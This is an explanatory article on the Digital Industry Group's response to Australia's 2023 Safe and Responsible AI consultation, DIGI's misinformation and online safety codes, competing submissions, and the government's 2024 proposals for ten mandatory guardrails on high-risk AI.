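# DIGI's 2023 submission to Australia's Safe and Responsible AI consultation

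## The 2023 consultation and the industry group that answered it

The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) is a non-profit association that lobbies for large digital platforms in Australia, including Apple, Google, Meta and TikTok. In 2023 it responded to "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", a federal government consultation on how to regulate artificial intelligence. DIGI reportedly argued that existing rules were enough and that rushed laws could hold back innovation. The consultation began a policy process in which the government proposed, in September 2024, ten binding duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI.

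The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Department) opened the consultation on 1 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's public release. Australia had no statute written for AI. It had voluntary ethics principles from 2019, and its general laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, also applied to AI. In its public notice, the Department (2023) noted that other countries were already looking at new forms of governance, and invited views on voluntary tools, enforceable laws, or both.

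Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, sounded rather more decided. In the launch press release, *Safe and responsible AI*, he called the task "a balancing act" but insisted on appropriate safeguards. Renju Jose reported for Reuters the same day, in *Australia says tougher laws needed on artificial intelligence*, that Husic acknowledged gaps in copyright, privacy and consumer law and said the government would consider banning high-risk uses if the consultation showed strong demand for it. Husic also released a scientific report on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. One misuse predicted in the report was a flood of machine-written submissions to parliamentary consultations.

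Trade was also a factor, because Australia buys much of its AI from abroad. iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation* quotes the Department describing the country as a "relatively small, open economy" for which international harmonisation would be important. Singapore had taken a voluntary approach while the European Union and Canada were drafting binding laws, so harmonisation could mean strict or loose regulation, depending on which countries Australia chose to match.

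### What the Department asked

The discussion paper contained 20 questions. Its stated focus was "to identify potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape" and any further governance mechanisms that might help, as quoted in Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023). RIMPA's *Supporting responsible AI*, a call for comments from an association of records managers, reproduces the questions. They cover definitions, risks that existing law doesn't cover, overseas measures, differences between the public and private sectors, transparency, and whether to ban some applications completely.

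Two of the questions matter most for the later dispute, and Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* gives their numbers. In question 14 the Department asked whether respondents supported a risk-based approach to AI and, if not, what would be better. In question 20 it asked whether such an approach should be "a voluntary or self-regulation tool or be mandated through regulation", and whether it should apply to public or private organisations, to developers or deployers, or to all of them. (A developer builds an AI system; a deployer puts it to use.)

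A company could support a risk-based approach in its answer to question 14 at almost no cost, since such a scheme can be a checklist that nobody has to follow. Question 20, on whether the approach should be voluntary or mandatory, had more bearing on companies' costs. Respondents seem to have agreed on the first question and divided on the second. The Australian Government's reply to the submissions, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (January 2024), records consensus on a risk-based approach but mixed views on how to implement one, including whether assessment should be voluntary.

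The Department attached a draft with three tiers of risk to give respondents something concrete. The table below condenses the summary in *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, a briefing by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons.

| Draft tier | Impact | What the organisation would have to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training | Spam filters, computer chess, chatbots that direct customers to existing services |
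| Medium | High; ongoing and difficult to reverse | Detailed self-assessment, plain-language notices, extra risk management | A first assessment of a business loan applicant's creditworthiness, generative AI that assesses teachers and students, chatbots that direct people to emergency services |
| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment with peer review by external experts, published explanations, extra risk management | Surgical robots, self-driving cars that make real-time decisions |

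The draft involved outside experts only in the highest risk tier, so an organisation whose chatbot directed people to emergency services would have assessed its own system. The draft also left much to judgement, because the tier depended on how serious and lasting the impact would be. The European Union's proposed AI Act, by contrast, listed high-risk uses such as recruitment, medical devices and border control, so a company could check whether its use was on the list. The draft fitted general-purpose systems least well, because the tiers sorted AI by use and a large language model has no single use. The Department asked separately how a risk-based approach might apply to such models.

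Submissions were due on 26 July 2023, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources extended the deadline to 4 August. The Department counted more than 500 submissions in *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*, over a fifth of them from individuals. Another 345 people attended virtual town halls, and more than 200 attended roundtables. The Department had put submissions online by 22 September, when Copyright Agency announced their release in *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023).

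### Technology-neutral, risk-based and principles-based rules

Three terms recur in this debate, and people often use them together as though they meant the same thing.

Technology-neutral law regulates conduct or harm whatever technology is involved. Australian consumer law prohibits misleading conduct in trade, for example, so a business that publishes a false claim about its product can break the law whether a copywriter or a chatbot wrote it. Such law has the advantage that it already exists when a new technology arrives, but how it applies may be unclear. Respondents to the consultation were unsure whether a person who makes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) would be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct. The Australian Government counted at least ten legislative frameworks that might need updating or clarification for AI.

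Under risk-based regulation, duties grow with the likelihood and severity of harm, so the maker of a surgical robot has to do much more than the maker of a spam filter. DIGI (2024) similarly argued in a submission on online safety law that a calculator app should fall outside the scheme because it presents no safety risk, even though it may be on many phones.

Principles-based regulation sets outcomes or general duties and lets the regulated firm choose the method. For example, a principles-based rule might require a file-storage company to take proportionate steps against child sexual abuse material, while a prescriptive rule would require it to scan for known images. A general duty gives firms flexibility, but they may be less sure whether they have complied, and a regulator has more to prove.

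One law can be all three, and DIGI asked for roughly this combination in that 2024 submission. It wanted a common set of mandatory, enforceable requirements to replace the existing layers of codes and standards. A preference for principles over prescription is therefore compatible with binding law, and none of the three labels is an answer to question 20.

### DIGI and its members

Two weeks after the AI consultation closed, DIGI (2023) described itself in a letter to the federal communications department as an association that "advocates for the interests of the digital industry in Australia". It listed ten members: Apple, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and Yahoo. DIGI called them "founding members", but it used the same phrase for a longer list a year later, so these ten were probably just its members at the time.

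DIGI's 2023 membership list did not include Microsoft or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the two firms most closely associated with the chatbot boom. A Reuters story by Byron Kaye that September called Microsoft a member, and Reuters had to correct it. In 2023 DIGI represented two large developers of AI models, Google and Meta, and a number of companies that mostly used AI inside other products.

By July 2024 Microsoft, Discord and Twitch had joined. In a cultural policy submission dated 9 June 2026, DIGI (2026) listed thirteen members. The list adds HelloFresh and Pinterest and no longer includes X and Linktree, but DIGI introduced it with "including", so it may be incomplete.

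Lobbying is only part of what DIGI does. It also writes industry codes, and these are of two quite different kinds.

### The voluntary misinformation code

DIGI developed the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation with eight digital companies and launched it in February 2021, after the government asked for such a code in its response to an inquiry into digital platforms. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must publish and apply policies on false content, give users a way to report it, take measures to reduce its spread, and produce a transparency report every year. Optional commitments include acting on fake accounts, being transparent about political advertising and supporting researchers. According to *The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, a guide by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a signatory that does not adopt an optional commitment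 must explain why in its report. Signatories may also withdraw from the code.

In August 2023 the signatories to DIGI's voluntary code were Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and X. Three of these were not DIGI members, and five of DIGI's ten members (eBay, Linktree, Snap, Spotify and Yahoo) had not signed. Some of them may have had little reason to, given what their services do, but their absence shows that a voluntary code covers only the companies that choose to join. DIGI revised the code in 2022, partly to attract smaller platforms by lightening their reporting duties. When DIGI (2025) opened another review in September 2025, the code still had eight signatories, now including Twitch but not X.

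In an August 2023 letter, DIGI responded to a draft bill that would have given the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the media regulator, powers over misinformation codes. DIGI supported stronger oversight by the regulator, but asked Parliament to let the regulator demand a code only where the industry had failed systemically to deal with disinformation.

### The co-regulatory online safety codes

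The online safety codes have legal force. They are a form of co-regulation, in which industry drafts a code and a public regulator registers and enforces it. The regulator is the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), whose powers come from the Online Safety Act 2021. Section 141 of the Act covers requests for codes, section 140 covers registration, and sections 143 and 144 cover compliance and formal warnings (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021).

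According to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*, on 11 April 2022 the Commissioner sent notices to six industry associations, including DIGI, asking for codes on the worst category of online material, which includes child sexual abuse and terrorist content. The codes were to cover eight sections of the industry, from social media to equipment suppliers. DIGI led the drafting jointly with Communications Alliance, a telecommunications body, and by DIGI's account more than 285 industry participants took part over 21 months. The associations also ran the public consultation on their own drafts in September 2022 and submitted the results that November.

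The regulator, eSafety, can then register a code only if it is satisfied that the code meets the statutory requirements. The requirement that has caused trouble is that a code must provide "appropriate community safeguards", as eSafety (2023) put it in a summary of one decision. In February 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told the associations that their drafts were unlikely to pass. They resubmitted all eight on 31 March.

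Inman Grant accepted five codes, covering social media, app distribution, hosting, internet carriage and equipment, and refused two. One of the refused codes covered "designated internet services", a broad class that includes websites, apps and file storage. The other covered "relevant electronic services", such as messaging, online games and dating sites. eSafety objected that the first draft would not have required services like iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive to detect known child sexual abuse material, and that the second would not have required this of email services and some partially encrypted messaging services. Inman Grant called these basic requirements "non-negotiable". Apple and Google, which run iCloud and Google Drive, were both DIGI members.

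While the eighth code, for search engines, was still being prepared, Microsoft and Google announced that they would build generative AI into their search engines. On 1 June 2023, the day the Department opened its AI consultation, the Commissioner deferred a decision on the code because the draft did not deal adequately with this change. The associations submitted a new version on 14 August. The code that eSafety accepted in September requires search companies to take steps to keep child abuse material out of their results and to stop their built-in AI functions from generating synthetic versions of it.

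Both sides of the argument about AI law can cite this episode. A general online safety statute, passed before ChatGPT existed, produced binding rules on a use of generative AI in a little over three months. But the industry's first draft was not good enough, and the rules improved because a regulator could refuse to register that draft, a power nobody has over the misinformation code.

If a code fails, eSafety can write an industry standard itself, as it did for the two sections whose codes it had refused. According to eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*, the first five codes took effect on 16 December 2023 and the search code on 12 March 2024, but the two standards did not take effect until 22 December 2024, more than two and a half years after the first notices.

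Once a code or standard is in force, it applies to every provider in that section of the industry, including overseas companies that serve Australians. People can complain to eSafety, which can investigate, accept enforceable undertakings, and seek injunctions or penalties. In 2023 the maximum penalty was nearly $700,000 a day for a continuing breach.

A second round of codes deals with material unsuitable for children, such as pornography. On 1 July 2024 DIGI asked the reviewer of the Online Safety Act to recommend deferring this work until the review was over or allowing at least 12 months for it. The Commissioner issued the notices the same day, with a deadline of 19 December, and later extended it to 28 February 2025. eSafety registered three of the new codes in June 2025 and, according to its *Online Safety Codes and Standards*, the other six on 9 September. Those six took effect on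 9 March 2026, and they extend to AI companion chatbots, according to an eSafety release carried by Medianet (2025).

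## What DIGI and other parties argued

The text of DIGI's submission could not be found in searches, so this account of its 2023 position on AI relies on press coverage. According to Digital Watch's *Tech industry calls for AI-friendly rules in Australia*, a brief item on a digital policy news site, DIGI argued that existing rules were enough to handle AI and that rushing into new laws could hamper innovation. The item does not mention a submission, so DIGI may have made these arguments elsewhere, for instance to a journalist. A repost, Hi-Network's *Tech industry calls for AI-friendly rules in Australia* (2023), is dated 28 August, a little over three weeks after submissions closed.

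By "enough", DIGI could have meant that current law covers AI adequately, which would be a reason to oppose any new AI law. It could also have meant that regulators should try current law first and fill the gaps later, in which case it could end up supporting a new law. A short news item could easily describe either position as the view that existing rules are enough.

DIGI explained its reasoning at much greater length in other filings from the period. Those filings are about misinformation and online safety, so they show how DIGI tended to argue about regulation but not what it told the Department about AI.

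### Whether existing law was enough

On 18 August 2023 DIGI sent the government 47 recommendations on the draft misinformation bill. The first was to reconsider the bill's "very broad scope" in light of existing laws on harmful and misleading content, and to narrow it wherever the bill overlapped with those laws. DIGI wanted the bill to exclude economic harm because competition law, consumer law and anti-scam initiatives already dealt with it. It wanted to leave hate speech to laws of general application, partly because the harm of hate speech doesn't depend on whether a statement is true.

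This is a reasonable argument where another law does cover the harm. Duplicate rules cost money to follow and can leave it unclear which regulator is in charge. In July 2024 DIGI gave an example from the same bill. Under one clause, a misinformation code would have no effect on matters already dealt with by the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a government instrument that sets out what steps online services should take. But DIGI thought the scope of the Expectations was uncertain, so a company could not easily tell which regime applied.

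The argument has to be made separately for each harm, though, and the Australian Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for doctors, disagreed with it in healthcare. In its July submission (AMA (2023)), it described the regulation of AI in healthcare as a gap and called the governance responses so far inadequate. DIGI could have replied that the AMA wanted rules specific to healthcare, which health regulators could supply without a general AI statute. That is a decent answer to the case for an AI Act, but it concedes that existing rules were not enough in a field where errors can injure people.

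Google, a DIGI member, also wanted the law changed. Rappler, citing The Guardian, reported that Google asked the Australian government for "copyright systems that enable appropriate and fair use of copyrighted content" in AI training, with a way for owners to opt out. This is compatible with DIGI's position, since Google wanted a permission and DIGI was reportedly resisting new restrictions. It suggests that the industry objected to new restrictions rather than to any new law.

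The regulators may have been the respondents closest to DIGI's reported view. DP-REG, a forum of the competition and consumer, media, privacy and online safety regulators, made a joint submission on how its members' existing powers, and law reforms already under way, might deal with the risks of AI. It wanted the government to consider these before creating a separate regime for AI. DP-REG (2023) wrote in its own September summary that existing frameworks might be "utilised or strengthened". The regulators knew these laws well, but they had an institutional interest in keeping AI within their own remits.

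At least in press reports, they differed from DIGI in wanting general laws "strengthened". If stronger general laws are the alternative to an AI law, it matters how strong they become, and the misinformation bill was one of the reforms then in progress. DIGI supported the bill's aim of giving the media regulator more oversight, including the power to require records from platforms. However, it wanted the power to make codes and standards to cover only disinformation, not misinformation more generally, and proposed defining disinformation by deceptive, manipulative or "bulk, aggressive" behaviour.

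DIGI had good reason for caution here because the bill dealt with lawful speech, including political speech. That reason doesn't apply to most AI uses in the Department's draft tiers. For example, a rule about how a lender tests its credit model has little to do with freedom of expression.

Other business groups concentrated on how regulation should start. Communications Alliance (2023), DIGI's partner on the online safety codes, favoured a voluntary, light-touch start that relied on existing technology-neutral laws. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI 2023) also leaned towards a light or voluntary start. It speaks for businesses in every sector, through 430 local chambers and more than 70 national industry associations, so many of the firms it represents would have been buying AI systems rather than building them. Even a modest assessment duty could be a nuisance for a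 small firm that has bought a chatbot, and the firm may not know enough about the system to carry it out.

CHOICE, a consumer group, took the opposite view in its *Submission to the DISR*, writing that businesses using AI "should not be trusted to regulate themselves". It wanted economy-wide legislation with a risk-based framework inside it, prohibitions on some high-risk uses, new consumer rights and an AI Commissioner. It also wanted existing laws strengthened to deal with risks in particular sectors.

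An economy-wide law would be simpler for consumers, who would not need to work out which sector's rules applied before they complained. The best objection is that it would overlap with existing laws. CHOICE wanted both a new statute and stronger versions of the old ones, so Parliament would have had to decide which prevailed when a bank's credit model fell under both. That is a drafting problem, but legislators deal with it regularly, and it is more a reason to draft an AI law carefully than a reason not to have one.

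Existing law is harder to apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, argued that these models created risks the discussion paper had missed. Laws on privacy or misleading conduct mostly apply to what somebody does with a system, so they are less useful when the concern is what a model can do before anybody has put it to a particular use. Australia could have set conditions for selling or deploying these models locally, as it does for imported cars and medicines, even though most came from overseas and an Australian statute might have had little effect on how companies trained them.

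Many respondents seem to have found gaps in the existing rules. In a 2024 submission to the online safety review, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the consultation had indicated that current frameworks likely did not sufficiently address known AI risks. Respondents are not a random sample, and counting them can't settle a legal question. Still, if DIGI claimed that existing rules were enough, its claim was stronger than what the regulators said and hard to reconcile with the doctors' evidence.

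### Whether new laws would hold back innovation

DIGI's August 2023 letter on misinformation indicates how long it thought lawmaking should take. DIGI asked for a minimum of 12 to 24 months for industry to write a code, and then another 12 to 24 months with the code in force before the media regulator could find that it had failed and impose a standard. The regulator would therefore have had to wait at least two to four years after requesting a code before it could replace one that failed.

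DIGI also wanted to remove the regulator's power to make standards in "exceptional and urgent circumstances". Failing that, it asked for a definition of those circumstances and an expiry date for any standard made under them.

These periods are long for a technology that changes as quickly as generative AI. ChatGPT was less than nine months old when DIGI wrote the letter. But DIGI had worked on the online safety codes, which gave it some basis for thinking that codes take time. The emergency power would also have applied to speech, and governments are more tempted to declare an emergency over speech than over, say, medical software.

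DIGI's 2024 submission on online safety contains a better argument, about what happens to detailed rules once they exist. It called prescriptive requirements for new technologies "unsustainable given the pace of technological change", and listed the AI provisions that had already accumulated under one Act:

- the search engine code had requirements for AI features;
- the industry standards had separate categories for high-impact generative AI services and for platforms that distribute machine learning models;
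- the Basic Online Safety Expectations had new entries for generative AI and for recommender systems, which choose what content a user sees.

DIGI said it was unclear how far adding a chatbot to a search engine would turn the service into a "designated internet service", which has different duties. This was a practical problem because companies were adding generative AI to many kinds of products at the time. A rule against a specific harm, such as distributing child abuse material, would apply however the service was classified.

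Second, DIGI argued that a technology can help as well as harm. It cited Microsoft's use of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to help block content that broke the rules of its Microsoft Start service. If a law puts heavy duties on generative AI regardless of how it is used, a platform may find it easier to keep its old moderation software. DIGI did not show that any Australian rule had done this, but the concern is plausible, and a law can reduce it by exempting safety uses or regulating harms directly.

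The Human Technology Institute (2023), at the University of Technology Sydney, disputed the assumption that less regulation means more innovation. It accepted that poorly drafted laws can have a net negative effect, but argued that inadequate or uncertain law can "encourage harmful innovation and discourage responsible innovation". This could happen when one company pays for careful testing and a competitor skips it. The careful company has higher costs, and if customers can't tell the difference, it loses business. A binding minimum standard removes that disadvantage. Uncertainty about liability can also deter a cautious company while a reckless one goes ahead.

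DIGI partly agreed with this, at least about online safety, where it complained of an "unacceptable level of fragmentation, complexity, and uncertainty". The institute agreed with applying current law first and then filling the gaps. They differed more over the role of voluntary measures, because the institute thought self-regulation had had limited effect.

In its misinformation letter, DIGI asked for the bill to cover only harms that platforms could assess objectively from evidence of actual harm, not hypothetical examples. ADM+S, a research centre that studies automated decision-making, took a different approach to AI. Its *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023) gave qualified support to risk-based regulation because such regulation can prevent harm at the design stage, instead of leaving people to litigate afterwards.

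The researchers have the stronger argument when AI systems make decisions about people. Somebody wrongly refused a loan may never learn that a model was involved, and would struggle to prove a fault in it. If regulators wait for evidence of actual harm, they may wait a long time while the harm is happening. But acting earlier also places duties on companies whose systems would never have hurt anyone. DIGI proposed to address that problem by making the duties depend on risk.

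### The calculator app and the email service

In 2024 the government's reviewer asked whether a company's online safety duties should depend on its risk or its reach. DIGI replied that reach was relevant, particularly for social media, but could not be decisive, and that a service's purpose and what people could do with it mattered more. It gave the example of a calculator app, which stays harmless however many people install it because they can't use it to contact strangers or share pictures.

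The Online Safety Act covered calculator apps, along with timetables, weather sites and plumbers' web pages. In practice, eSafety was unlikely to act against the owner of a calculator app, but DIGI objected that this depended on the regulator choosing not to enforce the law. It wanted Parliament to exclude low-risk services from the scheme altogether. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a law that covered every product using AI would also cover many low-risk ones.

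DIGI's next example was more contentious. It said the reviewer should also reconsider "other low risk services such as email", which it said the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act both left out. The regulator, eSafety, also believed in proportionate regulation, but it had refused an industry code in 2023 partly because of how the code treated email.

Agreement on a risk-based approach settles little until someone has the authority to decide what counts as risky. The Department's draft for AI would have left most of those decisions to the organisations themselves. In online safety, DIGI wanted Parliament to define the harms and the regulator's remit, arguing that the Commissioner was otherwise making contested decisions without parliamentary debate. That is a fair point about democratic accountability, but Parliament is slow, and new kinds of harm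 would have to wait for an amendment. DIGI thought that focusing on harms instead of technologies would make amendments less frequent.

Although DIGI preferred principles-based regulation, it opposed a broad duty of care, which is a highly principles-based approach. It argued that common standards for services with similar functions would be easier to enforce, because a regulator enforcing a duty of care would have to show that carelessness had caused an identifiable injury to a user. It also rejected the comparison with workplace safety, arguing that platforms have a more distant relationship with their users than employers have with their staff, and that many online harms come from what users do to each other.

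Australian workplace safety laws weaken the point about injury, because they allow prosecution of a business that fails in its duty even if nobody gets hurt, and Parliament could write an online duty the same way. The point about distance is stronger, and would apply to many AI developers, who may never deal with the people their systems affect.

DIGI also asked that any change to the Commissioner's enforcement and investigative powers follow a thorough evaluation of the existing ones. This is probably the closest parallel to its reported view on AI. DIGI also described harm prevention as "very difficult to measure" and pointed out that parts of the scheme had not yet started. A government that accepted both points could spend years on the evaluation. The request would have been more useful with a deadline or some indication of what evidence would justify new powers.

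### Whether industry codes work

Reset.Tech Australia, a policy group that campaigns on digital threats to democracy, told the Department not to ask industry to write the detailed rules for AI. It recommended avoiding both voluntary and co-regulatory models because it considered them ineffective and out of line with best practice overseas. It said that industry-drafted codes had lowered safety standards, and cited a poll of 1,502 adults. The poll is useful evidence of public opinion, but members of the public are not well placed to know whether a code has reduced harm.

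Whatever polls show, a company that helps write its own rules has good reason to propose what it already does, and the regulator then has to negotiate for anything stricter. The first online safety drafts, which exempted file-storage services from detecting known abuse material, fit this description fairly well.

eSafety rejected the weak drafts, so the episode shows poor drafting by industry and effective control by the regulator. Reset.Tech needed to show that the codes eSafety accepted were weaker than the rules eSafety would have written itself. This is quite possible, because the statutory test requires appropriate safeguards, and a code can pass without being the best available. Comparing the registered codes with rules that a regulator wrote for similar services, in Australia or abroad, would test this properly.

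DIGI blamed the Act for the two refusals. It said industry had done "its best" but the categories were too broad for sensible rules. The category of designated internet services, for example, ranged from operating systems to pornography sites. It also said some providers could not inspect messages without breaking the law or weakening end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading them.

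This argument has some merit, since eSafety's own standards also had to divide the categories into many smaller ones. But it doesn't explain the gap on file storage, a recognisable type of service for which the drafters could have written separate rules. The encryption argument is stronger, though it applies only to services that use encryption.

The best argument for letting industry draft the rules is that companies know how their systems work and regulators often don't. A regulator that writes rules for a machine learning system without its developers' help is likely to require something impossible or overlook something developers could easily do. But regulators can get this knowledge through consultation, without letting industry write the first draft. DIGI itself praised eSafety's "very considered approach" to revising its standards after public comment.

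In 2023, DIGI asked that companies covered by a registered misinformation code be exempt from a standard unless the media regulator found systemic breaches. Industry would therefore have regulated itself first, with the regulator as a backstop. That arrangement requires a regulator with the power to step in, and Australia did not have one for AI in general.

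## How the government's 2024 proposals compare with DIGI's position

The government published its interim response to the 2023 consultation on 17 January 2024. It had decided that high-risk AI probably needed more rules, but had not decided what the rules should be or which law should contain them.

### The interim response

The Australian Government disagreed with the view attributed to DIGI on whether existing law was enough, though with varying confidence. In its opening summary, it wrote that the current framework "likely does not sufficiently address known risks", but it dropped the "likely" in a later list of what the consultation had made clear. Its main concern was that existing laws did too little to prevent harm from AI before it happened, and prevention matters more when a system acts quickly, affects many people and causes irreversible damage.

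The government reported that almost all submissions called for it to act on these harms. Respondents broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm, but disagreed about the remedy. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance from regulators, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act.

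If DIGI only wanted the government to fix existing laws first, its position was mainstream in the industry. The government had left that option open.

The government promised that low-risk AI, such as systems that monitor biodiversity or automate a company's internal processes, could continue "largely unimpeded". It would probably not have opposed DIGI's argument for leaving calculator apps alone. The government described high-risk uses as legitimate uses where harm could be difficult or impossible to reverse, but said it needed to do more work on a definition. It also recorded respondents' doubts about the risk-based approach, including that companies assessing their own systems would underestimate the risk and that Australia had no regulator to run such a scheme.

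The government said it would consider mandatory guardrails for these uses, covering testing, transparency and accountability. They might include independent testing before and after release, public reporting on training data, and named staff responsible for safety. Where a high-risk field already had mandatory requirements, the government would try to use those. It was less clear about whether it had decided to introduce new safeguards. It described its next task in one passage as working out "what" safeguards were appropriate, and in another as working out "whether" they were. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the press release for the interim response, Husic said the government had heard "loud and clear" that Australians wanted stronger guardrails.

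Meanwhile the government took three immediate steps. It asked the National AI Centre, a publicly funded body that helps businesses adopt AI, to develop a voluntary AI Safety Standard with industry. The Department would discuss voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material, and set up a temporary expert group to advise on the guardrails. The standard had some value regardless of what happened to the guardrails, because businesses had complained of too many competing principles and frameworks and wanted practical instructions.

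### The dispute over section 8A

Less than six weeks later, DIGI cited the interim response as a reason for the government to wait.

The dispute was about the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which cover social media, messaging services, websites and apps. eSafety can require companies to report on how they meet the Expectations and can issue a statement that a company has fallen short. In November 2023 Michelle Rowland, then Minister for Communications, announced plans to update the Expectations for generative AI. Information Age, a technology magazine, quoted her as saying there was "more industry can do" about harms the Expectations did not spell out. The draft added a section, 8A, for any service that used generative AI or enabled its use. Providers would be expected to take reasonable steps to build safety into these features and to minimise their use for unlawful or harmful purposes.

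In a letter dated 26 February, DIGI (2024) asked the government to defer section 8A until after the review of the Online Safety Act, which was due to finish that October.

DIGI first argued that the section was redundant. Sections 6(1) and 6(2) already required companies to take reasonable steps to keep their services safe and to minimise unlawful or harmful material, and under eSafety's guidance this applied however the material was generated. DIGI also complained about overlap with the industry codes. Under the same guidance, complying with a code was relevant to whether a company met the Expectations but not sufficient, so a company could follow a registered code on child abuse material and still fall short. DIGI wanted compliance with a code to count as meeting the Expectations wherever the two sets of requirements were equivalent.

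DIGI's second argument was that the Online Safety Act was technology-neutral, and that a section on AI would be a "considerable departure" from this. This argument was a little awkward because the search engine code DIGI had helped to draft already had specific rules for generative AI. DIGI could answer that codes are supposed to be specific and the Expectations broad. DIGI did say in its letter that codes and standards were the right place for minimum mandatory duties on "high-impact content".

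Finally, DIGI called the section premature. It quoted the interim response's list of immediate steps and argued that the government should let work on a voluntary standard proceed. It also said that adding AI to the Expectations before the review would constrain the reviewer, who still had to consider whether the Act should remain technology-neutral.

The interim response gives this last argument only modest support. The government had presented the voluntary steps as measures to take while it considered binding rules, and had listed online safety reform among the work already under way. The reviewer could also have recommended removing section 8A. A section that merely repeated existing expectations also seems unlikely to constrain anybody much. DIGI's best reply would be that it objected more to the precedent of naming a technology than to the duty itself.

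One of the draft's examples of a reasonable step was to ensure that training material for generative AI contained nothing unlawful or harmful. DIGI also noted that some companies use AI models internally to find harmful content. Such models may need to be trained on examples of that content, so a strict reading of the draft could have made these safety tools less effective.

The Australian Government went ahead with section 8A in its *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Amendment Determination 2024*, which took effect on 31 May 2024, the day after registration. DIGI had asked for at least six months' notice.

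The government largely accepted the premise of the duplication argument. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) said that section 8A was meant to reflect sections 6(1) and 6(2), and that the Expectations had always covered generative AI. The government wanted a separate section because of the increased risk. The *Explanatory Statement* also said that the section covered services at every stage of developing and deploying generative AI, and that what was reasonable would depend on what each provider controlled. A company supplying a model to other services might not have inferred this from a general duty to keep its own service safe.

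Some of the wording moved in DIGI's direction. The example about training material now applies only "to the extent reasonably practicable", a qualification missing from the draft as DIGI quoted it. A separate expectation about the best interests of children matches DIGI's suggested text word for word. The government also reduced regular transparency reports from an expectation to an example of a reasonable step, citing industry concerns that the burden outweighed the benefit. DIGI had criticised that proposal, but the government received 52 submissions, so crediting DIGI with any particular change would be rash. Brandon How, in *Tighter online safety ‘expectations’ to protect kids*, reported that the final version was largely unchanged from the draft.

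### Which AI systems would count as high-risk

On 5 September 2024 the government published its detailed plan for AI in general, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The Department now described the regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It said that many laws assumed a human had made the decision, and that people harmed by an opaque system could struggle to prove that it had harmed them. Existing duties also fell mostly on businesses that used AI, leaving gaps when developers trained the models.

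The expert group promised in January helped with the proposals. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) says that the group led the work and that its members included three ADM+S professors and Bill Simpson-Young of Gradient Institute.

To decide whether a use of AI was high-risk, an organisation would consider possible harm to:

- a person's human rights;
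- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position, or something similarly significant, such as access to housing or finance;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and extensive the harm could be. The Department thought a tool that decided whether job applicants were suitable would be high-risk, while one that filled in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. Rostering software was a borderline case that could be high-risk if, for example, it ignored employees' caring duties and so made it harder for them to work.

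The 2023 draft had put some duties on systems in every risk tier, including spam filters. The 2024 proposals would have put no new duties on low-risk systems, which was closer to the approach DIGI favoured in online safety. But high-risk systems would have faced more duties. A credit model, which the 2023 draft might have put in the middle tier, could have come under all ten guardrails.

The Department asked whether to replace these principles with a list of high-risk uses, as the European Union had done. A list is easier to apply but may cover harmless systems in a risky field. DIGI's general reasoning could support either answer, since DIGI liked principles but disliked uncertainty about which rules applied.

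The Department treated general-purpose models separately. It defined them as models that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes, and proposed to apply guardrails to all of them. It reasoned that nobody could foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a danger became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent it.

This was very different from judging a product by its purpose and what people can do with it, as DIGI wanted for online services. A small language model that a company had adapted to sort its email would meet the definition. The Department seems to have seen the problem, because it asked whether the guardrails should cover every general-purpose model or only some, perhaps those above a computing threshold, and whether low-risk models needed different guardrails. The European Union had basic duties for all such models and further duties for those posing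 "systemic risk". The Department wanted Australia's rules to align with those of other countries because most of the highly capable models were developed overseas.

### The ten guardrails

Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish an accountability process, with clear responsibilities and a plan for complying;
2. identify risks and reduce them;
3. secure their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
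4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards;
5. make meaningful human oversight possible;
6. tell people about AI-enabled decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge outcomes;
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that third parties can use to check compliance;
10. complete a conformity assessment and certify the result.

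Responsibilities would depend on who could control each risk. If an employer bought a tool to screen job applications, the developer would test whether it treated different groups fairly and explain the tool's data sources and limitations to the employer. The employer would tell applicants about the tool, deal with their complaints, and report serious failures to the developer. An employer usually can't inspect how a developer trained a model, so without the developer's duties it would be responsible for risks it had little means of finding.

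Developers of general-purpose models would have to run adversarial tests, which are designed to make a model fail or reveal dangerous capabilities. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose the training run to the government. Labelling, which was a voluntary project in January, became a duty to use "best efforts" to make AI-generated content detectable. The Department chose this softer standard because watermarking was still unreliable.

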